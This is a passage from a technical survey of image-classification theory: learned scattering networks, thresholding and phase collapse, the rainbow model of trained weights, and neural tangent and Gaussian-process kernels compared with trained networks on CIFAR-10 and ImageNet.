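| Class A | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Class B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The Fisher ratio rises to 0.70. A linear classifier that adds the first two outputs and subtracts the other two compares |h| with |v| and classifies 80% of the points correctly. If F is rotated by 45 degrees, however, both classes have the same spread along each new axis, so the rectified means are equal and the ratio stays at 0. F therefore has to suit the data, and the result gives no method for finding a suitable F.

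### Reducing the spread within each class

If the class means already differ, a network can improve the Fisher ratio by moving the examples of each class closer together. Soft thresholding does this by treating the variation within a class as noise. With a threshold of 1.5 times the noise's standard deviation, a coordinate that contains only noise loses more than 95% of its variance, while a large coordinate shrinks by only 1.5 standard deviations.

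Soft thresholding discards information, so the argument for rectifiers does not apply. Zarka and colleagues instead proved a bound under these assumptions:

- Each class is a mixture of Gaussian clouds, possibly many, and each cloud has variance σ² in all d directions.
- F is an orthogonal basis in which the centres of the clouds are sparse. More precisely, the r-th largest coefficient of each centre shrinks like r⁻ˢ for some s greater than ½.
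- The threshold is σ√(2 log d).

Let V be the variance of the cloud centres around their class mean. The total variance within a class is V + σ²d before thresholding. After multiplying by F, thresholding and multiplying by Fᵀ, it is at most

2V + O(σ^(2−1/s) log d)

and the squared distance that each class mean moves is at most of the same order as the last term. For s = 1, σ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the noise term σ²d equals 100, while σ log d is 0.92. The second number still has to be multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves open. The bounds also allow V to double, so they make a higher Fisher ratio plausible without proving that it rises.

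The researchers compared the two operations in networks with one learned frame and a linear classifier. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Representation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.4 | 60.5 |
| Soft threshold | 1.4 | 34.8 |
| Absolute value | 1.3 | 28.1 |
| Rectifier with a threshold | 1.3 | 26.5 |
| Fixed scattering transform | 0.8 | 27.7 |

MNIST digits are centred, so the average 3 looks different from the average 7, and reducing the spread within each class is enough. Objects in CIFAR-10 can appear anywhere in the image, so the class averages are nearly uniform areas of colour. Separating the class means matters more on CIFAR-10, and soft thresholding does worse than the absolute value.

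These networks have no trained biases in the hidden layer, which limits the functions they can represent. The researchers constructed a two-class problem in which the label depends only on the distance from the origin, and the networks' error on it is at least 25% at any width. Ordinary two-layer networks with biases had errors of 1.6% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10, so classifying real images does not seem to require the missing functions.

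### The network and its results

The full network repeats a stage with three parts:

1. **Fixed wavelets.** The network filters each channel with a low-pass filter and with Morlet wavelets at eight angles and four phases (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees), which turns one channel into 33. It keeps every second position in each direction and rectifies the wavelet outputs. Shifting a wavelet's phase by 180 degrees reverses its sign, so the filters are sign-invariant and this step loses no information.
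2. **Learned projection.** At each position, a matrix P with orthogonal rows reduces the number of channels, to 64 in the first stage and up to 512 in later ones.
3. **Learned frame.** Another matrix F increases the number of channels again, for example from 512 to 2,048. The network applies a threshold to the result and multiplies by Fᵀ to return to 512 channels.

P and F combine channels at a single position, like the 1 × 1 convolutions in the earlier hybrid networks, and only the wavelets combine neighbouring positions. The network has four stages for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. After each training step, a correction moves FᵀF back toward the identity, which keeps the singular values of all the learned frames between 0.99 and 1.01.

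The trained matrices thus satisfy the tight-frame condition almost exactly, whereas the sparse scattering network missed its theorem's condition by a factor of about 120. But the thresholding theorem also relies on assumptions about the data that are much harder to check.

The next table adds the learned parts one at a time. The model with a fixed scattering transform also has trainable parameters, in the projection and linear classifier that follow the transform.

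| Network | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet top-1 error | ImageNet top-5 error | Parameters (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering transform | 27.7% | 73.0% | 54.1% | 25.9 million |
| With learned projections | 12.8% | 42.3% | 20.5% | 27.6 million |
| With projections and soft thresholds | 8.0% | 31.4% | 11.6% | 31.2 million |
| With projections and thresholded rectifiers | 7.6% | 29.7% | 10.7% | 31.2 million |
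| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 8.8% | 30.2% | 10.9% | 11.7 million |

Learned projections reduce the top-1 error on ImageNet by 30.7 points, and thresholded rectifiers reduce it by a further 12.6. The sparse scattering network had an error of 40.8%. Learning at every scale therefore works much better than learning only at the end. The best version uses thresholded rectifiers, which both separate the means and reduce the spread, so neither result describes it exactly.

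Zarka and colleagues also measured the Fisher ratio after each layer on CIFAR-10. It rose from 1.8 for the pixels to 40 at the end of the network. Thresholding increased it in all four stages, including from 25 to 40 in the last. The wavelets and projections together raised it overall but reduced it once, from 13 to 11, because a projection can discard useful directions.

The network has 31.2 million parameters, 2.7 times as many as ResNet-18. Based on the layer sizes, about 23 million of them are in the projections, because each projection processes 33 wavelet channels for every channel that enters the stage.

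### Adjusting the wavelets

Another way to improve the scattering transform is to adapt its wavelets. *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) describes a version that learns the width, orientation, frequency and aspect ratio of each Morlet wavelet. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier.

| Filters | 100 training images | 1,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wavelets | 36.0% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
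| Four learned numbers per wavelet | 37.8% | 57.4% | 69.6% |
| Every pixel of each filter learned | 32.3% | 51.9% | 64.5% |

Learning every pixel of the filters performed worse than leaving them fixed, even with the full training set. The adapted wavelets remain easy to interpret. They became more selective about orientation on CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, and less so on textures, perhaps because objects have more informative edges. On textures, adapting the wavelets did not improve accuracy with a linear classifier (66.1% against 66.2%).

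The 4-point gain on CIFAR-10 is much smaller than the 14.9 points that learned projections add to fixed wavelets, although the two experiments used different numbers of scales. The fixed transform therefore seems to fall short on photographs mostly because of how it combines channels, not how it filters the image.

### Phase collapse

The success of thresholding in these networks seems to support the view that deep networks work by computing sparse representations, but Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021) argue in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* that discarding the phase of wavelet outputs is more important.

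The output of a complex wavelet has a modulus, or strength, and a phase, which is an angle. Guth and colleagues proved that, for a wavelet ψ with centre frequency ξ and bandwidth σ, moving an image x by τ approximately multiplies the output by e^(−iξ·τ), which changes only the phase, with an error of at most σ|τ|‖x‖.

If objects of each class appear at slightly varying positions, so that all phases of the wavelet outputs are equally likely, the average output is zero for every class. For example, the outputs might have modulus 1 in one class and modulus 3 in another, with random phases. Soft thresholding by 0.5 changes the moduli to 0.5 and 2.5 but leaves the phases random, so both averages remain zero. Taking the modulus instead gives averages of 1 and 3, which a linear classifier can tell apart.

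Ordinary networks can discard phase without using complex numbers. If a wavelet's output is a + ib, adding the rectified outputs at four phases (a, b, −a and −b) gives |a| + |b|, which is between 1 and 1.41 times the modulus. Some filters in AlexNet's first layer form pairs with the same orientation and frequency but different phases.

To test the idea, the researchers built a network that contains only fixed wavelets, moduli and learned projections. Each layer computes

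xⱼ₊₁ = |W Pⱼ xⱼ|

where W applies the wavelets and Pⱼ is a learned 1 × 1 convolution. There are no thresholds and no trained biases. In a second version, each layer also passes on a copy of the wavelet outputs before the modulus, so later layers can still use the phase. The researchers then replaced the modulus with operations that change the strength of an output but keep its phase. The table shows the error on CIFAR-10.

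| Operation | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 11.7% | 7.7% |
| Soft threshold | 36.7% | 22.5% |
| Sigmoid of the strength | 38.5% | 17.0% |
| Fixed scattering transform, for comparison | 27.7% | – |

On ImageNet, the version with the copy had a top-1 error of 30.1%, about the same as ResNet-18's 30.2%, but it needs 62.8 million parameters. On CIFAR-10 it has 83.1 million, about 300 times as many as ResNet-20.

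The result does not depend on wavelets. Removing the biases from an ordinary ResNet-18 raised its top-1 error on ImageNet to 32.6%. Replacing the rectifiers with absolute values, which discard the sign of each number, gave an error of 35.3%, while three functions that preserve the sign gave errors between 44.6% and 50.0%.

Guth and colleagues also offer a qualitative explanation of why repeated thresholding stops helping. They proved a lower bound on how random the phases of a representation are, and the bound rises as the representation becomes sparser. When the phases are independent and completely random, an orthogonal change of basis can reduce the ℓ1 norm only by a limited factor, to about 89% of its value in numerical tests, so another dictionary can add little sparsity. The argument covers only orthogonal matrices.

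The sparse coding networks of the last section do improve with several layers. Guth and colleagues attribute this to the networks' nonnegative codes, since a rectifier discards signs as well as small values. Their experiments make this plausible, but they tested their own architecture and ResNet-18, not the sparse coding networks.

### When the phase is useful

Phases also contain information about position, and passing them on reduced the phase collapse network's top-1 error on ImageNet from 35.9% to 30.1%. They matter even more for tasks that require an output for every pixel. In *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions*, Marrakchi and Matei (2026) trained networks with fixed wavelets followed by a learned decoder to remove noise from photographs. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which each additional decibel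 means about 21% less squared error.

| Network | Quality |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scattering coefficients | 24.19 dB |
| Coefficients at every pixel | 26.36 dB |
| Phases added | 27.39 dB |
| Best version, with modulus and phase as separate inputs | 27.41 dB |
| DnCNN, a fully learned network | 29.27 dB |

Adding the phases improved the result by 1.03 dB. When Marrakchi and Matei randomly rearranged the positions of the phases in the trained network, quality fell by 1.26 dB, but rearranging the moduli lowered it by only 0.25 dB. The decoder therefore relies on phases to place edges correctly. With fixed wavelets, the network still scored 1.86 dB below DnCNN, and the gap grew to 2.81 dB with a tenth of the training images. For this task, unlike for classification, the fixed layers did not help when data were scarce.

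The two findings are compatible, because a classifier should ignore small movements and a denoiser has to reproduce them. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an experiment on four image classifiers. In their hidden layers, the researchers combined the phase or sign of one image's features with the magnitudes of another's. At the last block, the prediction followed the image that supplied the phase or sign in 75% to 91% of cases. This result looks more like a contradiction, but it does not show that classifiers use the phase of the original wavelet outputs. The experiment tested the phases and signs of learned features, and in the ResNet these decided the class only in the last few blocks.

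### The rainbow model

The learned matrices in these networks contain millions of numbers, and retraining from a different random start produces different ones. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) look for properties that stay the same between training runs.

Earlier experiments had shown that two wide networks trained on the same task have nearly the same kernel at each layer, meaning nearly the same inner products between the representations of different images. Their representations must therefore be approximately rotations of each other, and the next layer's weights can compensate by rotating too. Suppose a hidden layer in one network outputs (2, 1) and the next layer has weights (5, 0), giving a weighted sum of 10. If both vectors are rotated by about 53 degrees in another network, the output is (0.4, 2.2), the weights are (3, 4), and the sum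 is still 10.

The rainbow model treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a probability distribution that belongs to its layer. It builds a network as follows:

1. Draw the weights of all neurons in the first layer independently from the first distribution.
2. Find the rotation that best aligns this layer's output with that of an infinitely wide reference network.
3. Draw the weights of the next layer from its own distribution, and apply the inverse rotation to them.
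4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining layers.

Guth and colleagues proved that as the layers become wider, the kernel at every layer and the network's output approach fixed functions that do not depend on the particular random weights. The proof assumes that the inputs have finite average energy, the nonlinear function has bounded slope and the weight distributions are not too spread out. The variance of the representation along its m-th principal direction must also shrink fast enough, like m^(−α) with α above 1. The squared error of a one-layer network of width n then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−η), where η = (α − 1)/(4α − 2) is at most ¼. In a deep network, the errors of the layers add up.

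The Gaussian version of the model describes each distribution by its covariance matrix C alone. One can then write a layer's weights as

W = G C^(1/2)

where the entries of G are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and C is expressed in the rotated coordinates of the previous layer. If C is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, every neuron has a different weight for the first input and a weight of zero for the second. The layer has learned to use only the first input, and no individual neuron shows this more clearly than the others. Guth and colleagues accordingly regard the main directions of C as the learned features. In trained networks, C typically has low rank, so each layer selects a small number of directions and then expands them with random weights. If C were the identity at every layer, the limiting kernel could represent only the functions that a one-layer kernel can, however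 deep the network.

The researchers tested the Gaussian version on learned scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the covariances from trained networks, discarded the weights and drew new ones from Gaussian distributions with those covariances. The new networks were about as accurate as the trained ones if the layers were wide enough. Training mainly changed the covariances and left the random part G nearly unchanged. The principal components of a layer's inputs, computed without labels, approximated the directions that the covariance selects well.

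Guth and colleagues consider the Gaussian version too restrictive to fit all trained networks. It works approximately for scattering networks, where the wavelets are fixed and training affects only the channels. The general rainbow model allows other distributions, but describing them takes more than a covariance matrix. Neither version predicts the result of training, since the distributions have to be estimated from trained networks.

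### Starting from an exact scattering transform

A network with an understandable structure can still learn weights that nobody understands. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) distinguish interpreting an architecture from interpreting its trained weights. An unrolled sparse coding network, for instance, has the same general interpretation whatever dictionary it learns. They try to achieve the second, stronger kind of interpretation for textures by starting from weights that compute an exact scattering transform and limiting how far training can move them.

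The scattering transform suits textures under the assumption that each image is a sample from a random process whose statistical properties are the same everywhere, and that averages over one large image approximate the averages of the process. Scattering coefficients are such averages, so they should be similar for images from the same process. Real photographs only partly fit this assumption, and training is meant to correct for the difference. Training can change every filter and combine information from different colour channels, while a penalty proportional to ‖Θ − Θ₀‖² keeps the weights Θ close to their starting values Θ₀.

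The penalty also has a statistical justification. Suppose the weights stay within a distance R of Θ₀ and there are M training images. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new images exceeds a stricter version of the training error by at most

4 √[ (R² h ln(4dh)/τ² + ln(6M/δ)) / (M − 1) ]

where d is the number of weight matrices and h their largest dimension. The stricter training error also counts images on which the correct class leads by less than a chosen margin. The theorem requires that a change of size τ in the weights never changes the outputs by more than a quarter of this margin. If the first term under the root dominates, halving R gives the same guarantee with about a quarter of the images. The researchers use the bound as a reason to stay near Θ₀ and do not calculate its value for their networks.

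They compared the fine-tuned transform with the fixed transform, the same network started from random weights, and the architecture of Zarka and colleagues. The four datasets were SuroTex (textures), DTD (photographs labelled by texture), EuroSAT (satellite images) and MINC-2500 (materials in everyday photographs). With very little training data, the fine-tuned transform was the most accurate. As the training set grew, the Zarka architecture overtook it on MINC-2500, whose images are the least like pure textures. On the other datasets, the fine-tuned transform remained the best or close to it.

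Networks whose weights moved less during training tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The penalty gave higher accuracy than either no penalty or the usual penalty on large weights, and the filters still looked like wavelets after training. But a small distance between two sets of weights does not guarantee that the networks compute similar functions. The interpretation is only approximate after training and becomes less reliable as the weights move further.

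### The learned channel matrices

The properties of the wavelets in these networks are known, but those of the matrices that combine their outputs across channels are not. Zarka and colleagues call understanding these matrices a major open mathematical problem. Without a theory of them, researchers cannot determine which classification problems such networks can solve, or prove that the Fisher ratio rises from layer to layer.

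Part of the explanation is that small deformations change the scattering coefficients approximately linearly, so a projection can remove the directions of these changes if they do not help to distinguish the classes. If rotating an image never changed its class, fixed wavelets along the angles could do part of this work, but learned projections are more accurate.

Guth and colleagues also note that the average modulus of a channel is proportional to its ℓ1 norm, which measures its sparsity. Training therefore favors combinations of channels that are sparse for some classes and not for others. This describes what a good projection achieves, but it does not predict which combinations training will find for a given set of images.

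The rainbow model reduces the matrices to their covariances, whose main directions are close to the principal components of the layer's inputs, the directions in which the inputs vary most. It is not known why these directions also separate the classes.

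## Kernels of infinitely wide networks

The rainbow model of Guth and colleagues draws the weights of each layer from a distribution shaped by training. If the distributions keep their initial form, one can calculate the model's kernel from the architecture alone. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers derived such kernels for increasingly realistic networks and compared kernel regression with the trained networks. These comparisons separate the contribution of a network's architecture from that of feature learning.

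### Random features

Kernel regression normally avoids computing features, because the list may be infinitely long. In 2007, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht instead replaced the infinite list with a short random one. Take the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2). Draw a vector w with standard Gaussian entries and a number b between 0 and 2π, and define the feature

z(x) = √2 cos(w · x + b)

The average of z(x)z(y) over all b is cos(w · (x − y)), and the average of this over all w is the Gaussian kernel. The mean over m random draws therefore approximates the kernel with an error that shrinks like 1/√m. For two inputs at distance 1, the kernel is 0.607, and the typical error with 10,000 features is about 0.008. A linear model on 10,000 features can then closely approximate kernel regression without a Gram matrix.

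These features are also the hidden layer of a network with cosine activations and untrained weights. Other activation functions lead to other kernels. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (Han, Zandieh and colleagues, 2022) lists more than a dozen such functions, including the rectifier.

### Two kernels for one network

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x), with σ(u) = √2 max(u, 0)

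All the weights start as standard Gaussian numbers, and the factor √2 keeps the signal at about the same strength from layer to layer.

If only the last layer, the numbers aᵢ, is trained, the model is linear in the fixed features σ(wᵢ · x)/√m. As m grows, the inner product of two inputs' features approaches the average

K(x, y) = E[σ(w · x) σ(w · y)]

K is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Before training, the network's outputs are sums of many independent random terms, so in the infinite-width limit they follow a Gaussian process with covariance K.

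Training all the layers leads to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. Its features are the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. The derivative with respect to aᵢ is σ(wᵢ · x)/√m, and the derivative with respect to wᵢ is aᵢ σ′(wᵢ · x) x/√m. Since aᵢ² averages 1, the inner product of these features for two inputs approaches

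Θ(x, y) = K(x, y) + (x · y) K̇(x, y), with K̇(x, y) = E[σ′(w · x) σ′(w · y)]

For the rectifier, both averages have simple formulas. Let x and y have length 1 and form an angle θ. The product of the two slopes is 2 if w · x and w · y are both positive, and 0 otherwise. In the plane of x and y, each condition holds on a half circle of directions, and the half circles overlap in an angle of π − θ out of 2π. This gives

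K̇ = (π − θ)/π

K = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π

| Angle between x and y | x · y | K | K̇ | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.667 | 0.942 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.318 | 0.5 | 0.318 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a deeper network, each additional layer repeats the calculation with the previous layer's K in place of the inner product. At 60°, the first layer gives K = 0.609, which is the cosine of 52.5°. Putting this angle into the formulas gives K = 0.684 and K̇ = 0.708 for the second layer, and the tangent kernel becomes 0.942 × 0.708 + 0.684 = 1.351. Each further layer moves K closer to 1 for every pair of inputs, so in a very deep network of this kind all inputs are nearly indistinguishable under K.

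### Why training becomes kernel regression

Let W be the list of all weights and W₀ their starting values. For small changes, the output is approximately

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ∇f(x; W₀) · (W − W₀)

This is a linear model whose features are the derivatives at the start of training. It is accurate for wide networks because their weights hardly move. Each of the m neurons affects the output through a factor of 1/√m. If every neuron's weights move by about 1/√m, the output changes by about m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1, which is enough to fit a label. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by roughly 0.01 from a starting size of about 1, so few rectifiers switch on or off and the derivatives barely change. Researchers call this regime lazy training.

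Under gradient descent with very small steps on half the squared error, the prediction for any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Suppose a network is trained on one example with label 1, and its output starts at 0. Since Θ = 2 for an input paired with itself, the output on this example at training time t is 1 − e^(−2t). For an input at an angle of 60° to the example, the output changes at 0.942/2 of that speed and ends at 0.471. At 90°, it ends at 0.159. These are the predictions of kernel regression with Θ. With many examples, the change in the network's output is likewise given by kernel regression on the labels minus the starting outputs.

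The formula also guarantees that the training error shrinks exponentially to zero if the Gram matrix of Θ has no zero eigenvalue, even though the loss is not a convex function of the weights. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that stopping training early acts much like adding a constant to the diagonal of the Gram matrix.

### Kernels for images

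The kernels above depend on images only through the lengths and inner products of their pixel vectors, so they ignore which pixels are neighbours. On CIFAR-10 they reach only about 60% accuracy. Convolutional kernels keep track of the similarity between every position in one image and every position in the other. Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, build them from four operations:

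1. **Input.** For each pair of positions, take the inner product of the two pixels' colours.
2. **Convolution.** Add up the similarities of corresponding pixels in the 3 × 3 windows around the two positions.
3. **Rectifier.** Apply the formula for K to each value.
4. **Pooling.** Average the values over all pairs that take one position from a block in the first image and one from a block in the second.

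Repeating the last three operations and pooling until a single number remains gives the NNGP kernel of a deep convolutional network. The calculation uses no individual filters because the formula averages over all of them.

Pooling greatly affects how a kernel compares shifted images. For example, the two-pixel rows x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) show the same bright pixel in different places. Without pooling, the kernel adds up the products at matching positions, which gives 0 for x and y but 1 for x and itself. With pooling over the whole row, it averages all four products, which gives ¼ in both cases. Li, Wang and colleagues proved in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) that pooling over the whole image is equivalent to adding every shifted copy of each training image to the training set, if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. Many of these copies look unrealistic,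 so Li and colleagues proposed local average pooling, which corresponds to shifts of only a few pixels.

### CIFAR-10 accuracy, 2019 to 2023

In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues published the first efficient exact algorithm for the tangent kernel of a convolutional network. The kernel's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 78%, 6 to 7 points below the trained network with the same architecture. Local average pooling raised this to 81%. Li and colleagues reached 89% by also preprocessing the images with a layer of random patches from the training set and adding mirrored images. SimplePatch later isolated the patch layer.

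Shankar and colleagues obtained similar accuracy without the patch layer, though they still whitened the images. They used the Myrtle family of networks, which contain only 3 × 3 convolutions, rectifiers and 2 × 2 average pooling. Their best kernel had ten layers and replaced the rectifier's formula with a similar Gaussian one. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, tuned this design further and enlarged the training set twentyfold with randomly altered copies of the images.

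| Year | Kernel | Training images | Kernel accuracy | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Convolutional tangent kernel | Original | 78% | 84–85% |
| 2019 | NNGP kernel with local pooling | Original | 81% | – |
| 2019 | Same, on random-patch features | With mirrored copies | 89% | – |
| 2020 | Myrtle, 10 layers | With mirrored copies | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| 2023 | Tuned Myrtle | Enlarged 20 times | 91.2% | 96.0% |

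The trained network in the last row is the ten-layer Myrtle network of 2020 with more extensive augmentation, so the comparison is not exact. The 89.8% is slightly inflated because Shankar and colleagues used test accuracy to choose one setting, which added about 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 harder photographs, the kernel scored 78.3% and the network 84.8%.

Without whitening, the accuracy of the five-layer Myrtle kernel fell by 8.1 points, but the accuracy of the trained network fell by only 2.0. A plausible explanation is that a network can learn suitable filters from unwhitened pixels, whereas a fixed kernel cannot.

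### The cost of exact kernels

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, so computing a convolutional kernel with pooling for one pair of images takes about a million comparisons per layer until pooling reduces the number. The training and test sets together contain 1.8 billion pairs. Adlam and colleagues estimate that processing all the pairs takes less than a minute of GPU time with a simple Gaussian kernel and around 300 hours with a Myrtle kernel. Shankar and colleagues needed about 1,000 hours for their largest kernels, and Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 for a network that pools only at the end.

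A trained network takes far less compute. Han and colleagues measured 151 hours on an A100 GPU for the five-layer Myrtle kernel, which reaches 86% to 87% accuracy. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a convolutional network that does this on the same type of GPU. The kernel took about 165,000 times as long and was 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate.

The difference grows with more data. A training set 20 times larger requires 20² = 400 times the storage and, for a direct solution, 20³ = 8,000 times the computation. Adlam and colleagues avoided the direct solution with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate answer step by step and needs only products of the Gram matrix with vectors. They still had to compute and store the matrix, which took up about 100 terabytes for 5 million examples.

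Numerical precision is also a problem because the eigenvalues of these matrices span many orders of magnitude. Lee and colleagues found that, for networks with global pooling, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic exceed the smallest eigenvalues beyond about 10,000 images.

ImageNet would be even harder because its images are usually 224 pixels wide, seven times the width of CIFAR-10 images, so each kernel value would take 7⁴ = 2,401 times as much computation. The closest test so far is Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. Adlam and colleagues reached 44.7% accuracy on it, compared with 43.1% for a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation.

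Random features can reduce the computing time. *Scaling Neural Tangent Kernels via Sketching and Random Features* (2021) reports 72.1% accuracy with 16,384 such features for a three-layer convolutional network, at least 150 times faster than the exact calculation. Han and colleagues used a similar method to cut the computing time for the Myrtle kernel from 151 hours to 1.4, but its accuracy was only 78.1%. SimplePatch, with one layer of patches, reached 86.7%.

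### What a fixed kernel cannot learn efficiently

In *Why bigger is not always better*, Aitchison (2019) attributes the weaker performance of infinite networks to their fixed kernel, which rules out feature learning. A counting argument shows how many more examples a fixed kernel can require.

Suppose each input consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of three of them, such as x₄x₁₇x₆₀. The learner does not know which three. The label is then a polynomial of degree 3 that depends on three hidden directions, and there are N = d(d−1)(d−2)/6 possibilities. For d = 100, N is 161,700. For kernel regression with n examples and a fixed kernel, the mean squared error, averaged over all N possible labellings, is at least

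1 − n/N

while always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. The proof has three steps:

- The prediction is a weighted sum of the n functions k(x₁, ·), …, k(xₙ, ·). These functions do not depend on the labels, so all possible predictions lie in the same n-dimensional space, whichever triple is the right one.
- The products for two different triples are orthogonal, because at least one of the numbers appears in only one of them and averages to zero. Each product also has an average square of 1.
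- If one projects N orthogonal functions of length 1 onto an n-dimensional space, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most n. On average, the space therefore captures at most a share n/N of each function, and the rest is error.

Reducing the error to one half thus takes at least 80,850 examples for d = 100 and about 83 million for d = 1,000. The kernels of fully connected networks treat all coordinates alike, so every triple is equally hard to learn and the bound holds for each one, on average over random training inputs.

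A learner that searches for the right triple needs far fewer examples. A wrong triple predicts the label of a random example correctly half of the time, so the expected number of wrong triples that fit all 30 examples is 161,699/2³⁰, or about 0.00015. For d = 1,000, 40 examples give about the same expected number.

Networks do not search through all triples, however, so whether gradient descent finds the hidden directions is a separate question. Alex Damian, Jason Lee and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi proved in 2022 that it can for a large class of polynomials. If the polynomial has degree p and depends on r directions out of d, a network with one hidden layer needs about d²r + drᵖ examples, while kernel regression needs about dᵖ. For d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, this is about 2 million examples compared with a trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem requires the polynomial's average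 curvature to reveal all the relevant directions. The product of three coordinates does not meet this condition, because its average curvature is zero.

Photographs are much easier for kernels than these examples. Thiry and colleagues estimated that photographic patches have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than pixels, and a convolutional kernel already builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much feature learning adds in practice.

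### When trained networks beat their kernels

Lee and colleagues compared kernels with finite networks on CIFAR-10 for fully connected networks, convolutional networks without pooling and convolutional networks with global pooling. They started with conditions close to the theory, using small training steps and no penalty on the weights, then added common training practices one at a time.

Under the initial conditions and without augmented images, kernels beat fully connected networks and convolutional networks without pooling, but lost to convolutional networks with pooling. Fully connected networks remained behind their kernels even with larger steps, a weight penalty and early stopping. They caught up only when the researchers averaged the predictions of several networks, which suggests that their disadvantage came mostly from the randomness of the starting weights. For convolutional networks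 without pooling, combining a weight penalty with early stopping added 10 to 15 points and put them ahead of their kernels. Carefully tuned whitening reduced the pooled networks' lead to 1 or 2 points.

With augmented images, the finite networks do better. The next table combines accuracies from Lee and colleagues with the later kernel results of Adlam and colleagues for the first two rows.

| Architecture | Kernel | Network, small steps | Network, large steps and weight penalty |
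|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 81.3% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, global pooling | 84.8% | 84.4% | 86.7% |

The last column describes networks outside the lazy regime. Above a critical step size, the linear approximation fails even for wide networks, and a weight penalty pulls the weights toward zero instead of keeping them near their starting values. Step sizes this large and weight penalties are both common in practice, so tangent kernel theory does not describe most networks as people train them.

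Lee and colleagues also found that the NNGP kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, was usually more accurate than the tangent kernel, even though it takes about half the memory and computation. So training the earlier layers in the lazy regime does not replace feature learning.

Infinite width also removes a benefit of convolution. A convolutional network without pooling has the same NNGP kernel whether or not it uses the same filter at every position. When the researchers shifted the test images, a wide network of this type lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrow network with a weight penalty was much less affected.

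The advantage of finite networks shrinks when kernels are fitted to far more data. CIFAR-5m is a collection of millions of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. A Myrtle kernel fitted to 1.6 million of them reached 89.1% on the CIFAR-10 test images, against 89.0% for a ResNet-18 trained on the same collection. Adlam and colleagues found that the kernels' errors followed a power law as the number of examples grew over four to five orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off.

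### Kernels of infinitely deep networks

The theory so far lets the width go to infinity while the depth stays fixed. *Depth-induced NTK* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies growing depth instead. Its network adds up the outputs of K + 1 regularly spaced layers. The paper defines a modified tangent kernel as a sum of one term for each of these layers after the first, and lets K go to infinity.

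In a wide network, the kernel converges because it averages over many independent neurons. The layers of a deep network are not independent, since each one processes the output of the previous layer. Tian and colleagues therefore assume that every layer shrinks its input by at least a constant factor, which makes distant layers nearly independent. A version of the central limit theorem for weakly dependent terms then implies that the kernel value approaches a Gaussian random variable. This limit is weaker than in the wide case, where the kernel approaches a fixed number.

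The theorem that the kernel stays constant during training still requires the network's width to grow faster than K². The researchers checked it on networks of width K², where the average change in the kernel over 20 rounds of training fell from 0.019 for K = 5 to 0.004 for K = 15.

Their experiments on images fall outside this regime, because they used K = 25 and a width of only 20. They trained the networks, computed the kernels from the trained weights and used between 50 and 750 images for kernel regression. The deep kernel started out less accurate than the wide one, but after training it was about equal on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and clearly better on CIFAR-10. Since the kernel improved with training, this advantage reflects feature learning and is little evidence of how a fixed kernel of an infinitely deep network would perform.

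### Uses for the kernels

An early argument for tangent kernels was that they work well on small datasets. Arora and colleagues found the tangent kernel more accurate than the Gaussian kernel and several other standard methods on 90 small tabular datasets from a public repository. When Shankar and colleagues repeated the comparison, choosing the settings on four parts of each dataset instead of one, the difference disappeared. The tangent kernel averaged 83.2% accuracy and the Gaussian kernel 83.4%. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, Shankar and colleagues' convolutional kernel beat both the tangent kernel and a plain network of the same architecture, but the network did better than the kernel once it had batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network.

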